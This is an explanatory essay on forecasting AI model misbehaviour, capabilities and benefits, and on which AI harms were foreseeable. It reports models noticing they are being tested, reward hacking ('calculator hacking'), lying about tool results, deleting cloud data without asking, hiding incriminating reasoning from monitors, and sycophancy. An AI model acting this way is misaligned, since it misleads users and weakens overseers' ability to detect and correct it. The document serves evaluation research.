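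Those figures show that the model can recognise a test when asked to, but not that it thinks about tests while working. To measure that, the researchers had another model read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In a group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. However, one of the group's 15 tests, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied more than half of the samples and nearly all of the mentions. In eight of the others, the model never mentioned being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore varies greatly between tests, and a group's average can be misleading.

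Evaluation awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most aligned model in the world. The news site Transformer reports that the outside evaluator Apollo also found low rates of misbehaviour. But Apollo said that Astra was so often aware of being tested that these rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

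### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid all three problems with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another AI model, the grader, checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

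The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe or disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

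The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were closer to real predictions. The researchers registered them publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit those results.

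The simulation reduced evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, and it mentioned being tested even less often than in real use. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to mention tests when something odd happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file changing unexpectedly, and the replayed conversations may contain fewer of these events.

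### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the Challenging Prompts on the nine kinds of disallowed content that both covered, over three changes of model, for 27 cases in all. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

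The difference is large, but three of the older tests' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests gave no forecast. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the older tests got two. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right in 8 and the older tests in 9, about as many as coin-tossing would get right.

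A company deciding whether to release a model also can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. It is therefore more useful for the company to know how often those predictions get the direction right. According to the rates that Williams and colleagues published, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases, and in 10 of those the rate moved in the predicted direction, though sometimes only slightly.

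Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by copying last year's figures.

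The guess that nothing will change is therefore the right comparison, and overall the simulation did not beat it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates than GPT-5.2's rates were in 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues scored the forecasts with the formula used to calculate a language model's loss, and the simulation's average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66 per cent of the time.

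The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very accurate and others were far off, as these rates per 100,000 replies show.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
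| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation does best when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a company most needs a forecast. In 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, its prediction was closer than a guess of no change. It predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose.

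### Calculator hacking

The largest error was 21-fold, for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while acting as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn rewards in training without doing what its builders wanted.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been looking for it. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations from GPT-5. An automated auditor searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found calculator hacking. Because the new model writes its own replies, the simulation can reveal a habit that the old model never had.

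This is encouraging, but it is a single case, found in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. When GPT-5.4 came out, the same simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. So the method could have revealed the problem in one release and then given the company false reassurance about it in another.

For GPT-5.4, the auditor found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of an unseen kind at about 0.4 cases per 100,000, but Williams and colleagues claimed only to have ruled out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. Their bound is higher because they assumed only that the auditor would notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Even this bound depends on the auditor catching everything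 that appears ten times, and one success with calculator hacking can't establish that it does.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users have changed what they ask. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own users. Because the users and the model were the same as in real use, any error beyond chance had to come from the simulation. The researchers also measured the effect of the change in users' requests by comparing GPT-5.4's replies in those conversations with its replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

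Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is good news for OpenAI because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do.

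But users had only a few months to change their habits between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the two models were fairly similar. Williams and colleagues warn that the method might not work for a model that lets people do something quite new. They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusts its products between releases, which may explain some of this variation. The rate being forecast therefore keeps changing, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

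Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the company is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed a third model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had these resources, the judge chose the simulated transcript 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without them, the judge chose it 11.6 per cent of the time.

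### Whether anyone outside OpenAI has checked

OpenAI designed the method, chose the categories, and holds the data. The researchers reported several unflattering results, which is some reason to trust the rest. After seeing the outcomes, they noticed that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. They corrected the mistake, which had made the simulation look better against the no-change guess.

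A more serious problem is that the same grader, a version of GPT-5, produced both the forecasts and the results. If it misses some kind of deception, both will omit it, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its grader's findings, which reflect actual misbehaviour only if the grader is right.

No outside group appears to have repeated the study. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the main figures but doesn't check them. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because they don't have the conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, tested a substitute by replaying about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Its users had agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

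WildChat worked better than one would expect for its age. In the main study, forecasts based on it had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. But Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but would still need the company to reveal the real rates to find out how accurate the forecasts were.

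In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI again estimated rates of disallowed content by replaying conversations. It should then have compared these forecasts with what happened after release. But OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed the simulation too much to fairly validate the GPT-5.5 estimates for ChatGPT, and promised to make such checks possible in future. This was a setback, because without that comparison nobody can tell how accurate the forecasts were.

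The same document describes a better result for coding agents inside the company. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began to use the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. Agreement like this would make the method persuasive if it continued over many releases, especially if someone outside the company checked the results.

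### Failures too rare to observe

Replaying conversations can't measure a failure that never appears in the sample. OpenAI says its study couldn't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate rarer failures, researchers have used methods from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

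Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt that seems to fail may still have a small chance of succeeding. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. They can often calculate this without waiting for a failure, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a particular harmful sentence. They then look at the riskiest prompts. If p(n) is the probability for the riskiest prompt one would expect among n, they find that for large n it roughly follows

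−ln p(n) = C / n^d.

C and d are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The formula has the same form as the scaling laws for loss, with the number of prompts in place of the number of parameters.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful sentence, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have about a one-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A company could therefore test 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure and still learn that one of 100,000 users will probably find a prompt that produces the sentence about once in 60 tries.

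Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of prompts could be used to forecast the riskiest in a much larger set, using Anthropic's Claude models and mostly requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, including some with only 100 prompts to learn from, this fell to 72 per cent. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts were far off, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

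A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a company can still use a forecast that accurate to judge whether to expect a failure in its first week or not for years. The study's main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, so forecasting a billion real queries would mean extrapolating well beyond the range anyone has checked.

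Angell and colleagues object that Jones's team relied on hand-crafted stand-ins for harm, such as one particular sentence about a chemical, when a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Their own method estimates the chance of any harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for only a thousandth. In symbols, with k sampled answers, the estimate is

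(1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to it. With about 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see, and a company needs estimates for many prompts before it can predict anything about a new one. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, so most outsiders can't use it.

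### What builders can now forecast

Builders can best forecast a model's behaviour when the behaviour is fairly common, they already know to look for it, and people will use the new model much as they used the old one. The company behind the algebra tutor could replay last term's chats using its new model and estimate, probably to within a factor of two or three, how often the tutor will give away answers. It could also estimate how often the tutor will do something helpful, such as spotting the step where a pupil went wrong, although the OpenAI study tracked only misbehaviour.

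The company could not have tested its first tutor this way, because it had no earlier chats to replay. It would have a similar problem if the new version could see pupils' screens or email their teachers. To rule out a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations, it would have to look for one, for instance by paying people to try to make the tutor misbehave. OpenAI says its own models still need this kind of testing. Testers may well find a failure, but they won't learn how often ordinary users will meet it.

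Forecasts of deception also depend on whether the grader can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra may well be better behaved, since OpenAI also found less misbehaviour in several other tests, but some of the fall in flags could have come from reasoning that no longer reveals the misbehaviour.

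## How developers' forecasts of AI capabilities and benefits have turned out

A company can forecast how often its next model will misbehave by replaying last month's conversations, but it has no equivalent record for forecasting what AI will be able to do in three years or how much good that will bring. People often answer both questions with one forecast, although the errors can run in opposite directions. Broad panels of experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. But in an experiment on how much time AI tools saved experienced programmers, everyone who had made a forecast overestimated the time saved.

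### How fast the systems improved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a forecast that was clearly too low. The institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In late 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best score any model would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent, rising to 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent.

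That set had only 15 problems, so the experts expected about two correct solutions and GPT-5.2 produced five. The problems also change over time, and a model may do worse on the next set. A reader commented on the institute's post that earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two. The experts were wrong about the record score, but a model that solves 5 of 15 problems could have a true success rate on such problems anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent, so the result shows only roughly how far they underestimated its ability.

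Older forecasts erred in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and it has since scored their answers to 38 questions. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The specialists gave the actual results on these four questions an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

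People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom claimed some professional or academic experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
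| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

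The ranges show the best scores before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. All five benchmark forecasts were closer to the actual results than a guess of no change would have been. The forecasters did worse on what would happen outside the laboratory. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure. But the correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling it would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

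The AI Futures Project made much bolder forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

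These forecasters were fairly strict in grading their own predictions, a task in which people can be too generous, as Edison was with the phonograph. Counting every prediction equally would have given them a score of 75 per cent, but nearly half the predictions were about computing power, so they averaged over categories. They also admitted an error in a graph, published with the scenario, of the length of programming task that AI systems could complete. Actual progress was close to the pace in their model but only two thirds of the pace in the graph.

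### Whether laboratory staff forecast better

None of these studies separately scores AI company staff on questions whose outcomes are now known, so the studies don't show whether staff forecast better than outsiders. Staff might have an advantage because they see unreleased models and can use scaling laws to predict a new model's average error.

The 2022 tournament is the nearest thing to a test of specialist knowledge. Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may be more optimistic about new technology, which helps their accuracy when it advances quickly and hurts it when it doesn't. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking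 the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, which is a reason to give little weight to any one chief executive's prediction.

Leaders of AI companies have made much bolder forecasts than outside experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders' forecasts look better where the panel has been too cautious, but some leaders have also predicted advances too early. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood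 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at around 6 per cent, using its own definition of the term.

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. That October he said this had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in February that Anthropic's Claude Code was writing about 4 per cent of the changes that programmers save to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. That figure excludes all other AI tools, but it is far below 90 per cent. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics can disagree about whether the forecast came true.

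### A trial with experienced programmers

METR had already tested how much time AI tools save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

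They listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Chance then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial measured

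S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. A negative S means that AI saved time.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics specialists, who forecast a cut of 39 per cent, and 54 machine learning specialists, who forecast 38 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

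The machine-learning specialists included people from leading AI companies, but the published results don't separate them from the academics. All the specialists were given a full description of the trial and offered a cash reward for accuracy, but their forecast was further off than the programmers' own.

The programmers had some idea of where AI would help, as Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where the programmers had forecast the largest time savings. Screen recordings suggest where the extra time went on other tasks. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

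Sixteen people is a small sample, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The projects were also hard for an AI system to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code and the programmers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues note that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Their result is stronger evidence about how well people judge their own productivity than about AI tools in general.

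The trial also suggests a reason for caution in using revenue to judge AI's benefits. Many of the programmers kept using Cursor after the study, though it had apparently slowed them down. Rising revenue shows that many customers expect to benefit, but it doesn't measure how much they do.

### What had changed by 2026

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time, the returning programmers finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may instead have slowed the programmers slightly.

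METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. As a result, the experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

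*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights the data to try to correct for the programmers who refused to take part, and estimates a time saving of about 20 per cent under assumptions chosen to favour AI. That is close to what the programmers in the first trial had expected a year earlier, but the estimate can't show how much time AI saved those who refused.

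METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, distinguishing the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but gain little if the display hardly matters to her project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

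METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of those emailed responded, so the respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

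### From code to software that people use

Even when AI saves time, it may not produce much more of what customers want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier, to keep people with unrecorded AI use out of the comparison group.

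Among programmers who had adopted the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, saved changes to code rose by 180 per cent. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases (finished versions that other people can install) rose by 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps overall, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

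Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human work, such as reviewing code. How easily one can replace the other depends on a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. To see what this means, suppose that code (C) and review (R) matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then

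Y = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the amount of code and review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If AI makes code unlimited and free, output rises by only 26 per cent, because people still have to review it. (The equal shares are for illustration and are not the researchers' estimate.)

The study wasn't randomised, and people may adopt AI tools just as they are starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching programmers on their recent activity. They could not measure software quality directly or count what companies build for internal use. If AI helped programmers greatly improve their releases without making more of them, the study would miss most of that benefit.

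Other kinds of work have similar limits. The algebra tutor can write 100 practice problems in a minute, but its pupils have no extra time in the evening to do them. Their teacher may not trust its marking, and the school may not change its timetable to use the hours it saves. As with electric motors in factories, a gain on one task leads to wider benefits only when people check the work, change their habits and want more of the result. An AI company can measure its system's performance on the task on its own computers, but to measure the wider benefits it has to study other people's workplaces, sometimes for years.

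### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working at Google, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that vacancies were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, some 48 per cent more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his forecast about radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

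His forecast was much more accurate about the task than about the job. AI systems have become good at finding particular problems in medical images. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, radiologists using AI found at least as many breast cancers as those working without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings.

But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time reading images, and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. Many AI tools look for only one condition, and some do worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in their training data. Regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Faster reading can increase demand for radiologists, because doctors order more scans when results come back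 sooner. Someone who predicted the software's accuracy perfectly could still have been wrong about nearly all of these things.

### The unexpected success of ChatGPT

OpenAI underestimated how popular ChatGPT would become when it released it as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public (*The Inside Story of How ChatGPT Was Built from the People Who Made It*, 2023).

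The OpenAI team that released ChatGPT did not think it was much more capable than earlier systems. They told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that similar models had been available to programmers for almost a year. ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted, and anybody could now use it for free in a chat window. OpenAI knew roughly what its model could do, but it had underestimated how many people would want to use it.

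In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities used AI to classify a large sample of messages from personal accounts. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by July 2025. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later, so someone who looked only at what AI does for companies would miss most of this use. About 10 per cent of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, compared with about 4 per cent for computer programming.

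The uses that look important depend on the product. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and looked at whether people with no formal programming training could direct it through complex technical work. By comparing the tasks with freelance job advertisements, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25 per cent over the seven months.

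Both sets of records, like the algebra tutor's logs, fail to show what people gained. Anthropic's estimate reflects what someone might pay for a task, whether or not the finished work was useful.

### Forecasts that fail early and come true late

Developers could argue that many of these forecasts were only premature. Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, is remembered for saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The programmers in METR's study expected AI to save them time in early 2025, and by 2026 it probably did. Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from radiologists may also come true eventually.

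This is a fair defence of the builders' sense of direction, but people often act on the predicted date. An American who began medical school in 2016 could have finished training as a radiologist around 2025, when hospitals were short of radiologists. If universities had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans, even if his prediction came true in 2040.

AI systems' benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue rose faster than most forecasters expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI systems become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch largely agrees, but points out that revenue grew faster than even the optimists in its survey had forecast.

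A delayed benefit does not arrive automatically. According to Demirer and colleagues, whether more code leads to more useful software will depend partly on whether AI can write code that needs less review. A forecast that AI will do so is easier to check if it includes a date.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent yearly growth, a little above official projections. The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but in 2030 they could provide the missing comparison of accuracy between AI company staff and the other groups.

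It should be possible to check the forecast in METR's survey sooner. The median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR wants to ask the same people the same questions again. Their answers would show whether they still believe in the gain when the date comes, but someone would also have to examine the work to find out whether they are right.

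## Which AI harms were unforeseeable, unforeseen, or foreseen and disregarded

People can check a forecast of AI's benefits if it includes a date. Harms often get attention only after they happen, when the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen them. People can check that claim too, by finding out what researchers had already published, what the developer had tested and what its staff knew.

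### The three classes

A harm is unforeseeable if no reasonable, informed person could have expected it when the developer released the system. The damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer was unforeseeable in 1930. A harm is unforeseen if such a person could have expected it but the developer did not. A harm is foreseen and disregarded if the developer expected it, or had a clear warning, and went ahead without taking reasonable steps against it. A company that takes those steps and openly accepts the remaining risk has not disregarded the harm, even if it happens.

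Which of these classes a harm belongs to depends on how narrowly someone describes it. Anybody could foresee that a chatbot will sometimes give a child bad advice, but nobody could foresee that an algebra tutoring chatbot will tell a particular boy on a particular day to skip his insulin. A company looking for an excuse will prefer the narrow description, and its critics will prefer the broad one. The most useful description tells a tester what to try, as in "the tutor may give medical advice when a pupil mentions an illness".

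A harm that has already happened elsewhere is hard to call unforeseeable. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) lists several AI failures that repeated earlier ones. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. Microsoft's chatbot learned to repeat hate speech in 2016, and four years later a South Korean start-up's chatbot used offensive language with gay and disabled people. Feffer and colleagues think that developers often don't know about past incidents. If so, the later failures were unforeseen. But if Meta's engineers had read about Google's failure and never tested for the same fault, they disregarded the risk.

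Because of hindsight bias, only warnings from before the event count as evidence in the four cases below.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It therefore published only a small version at first, though it said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

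OpenAI had some evidence that the danger was real. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the full GPT-2 model, and the average score was 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. But hardly anybody seemed to be using the model for harm.

The harms came later, with better models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites filled mostly with AI-written articles by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, had used its models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

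OpenAI therefore predicted the right kind of harm but expected it to become common several years too early. It's hard to tell whether its caution helped, since a warning can look mistaken when people act on it and prevent the harm, as with the ozone layer. But two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, so OpenAI's delay can't be the main reason so little harm followed.

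### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Researchers had described this behaviour well before then. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, two of them made by OpenAI. They also found that people who rate answers sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which likely teaches models trained on those ratings to flatter.

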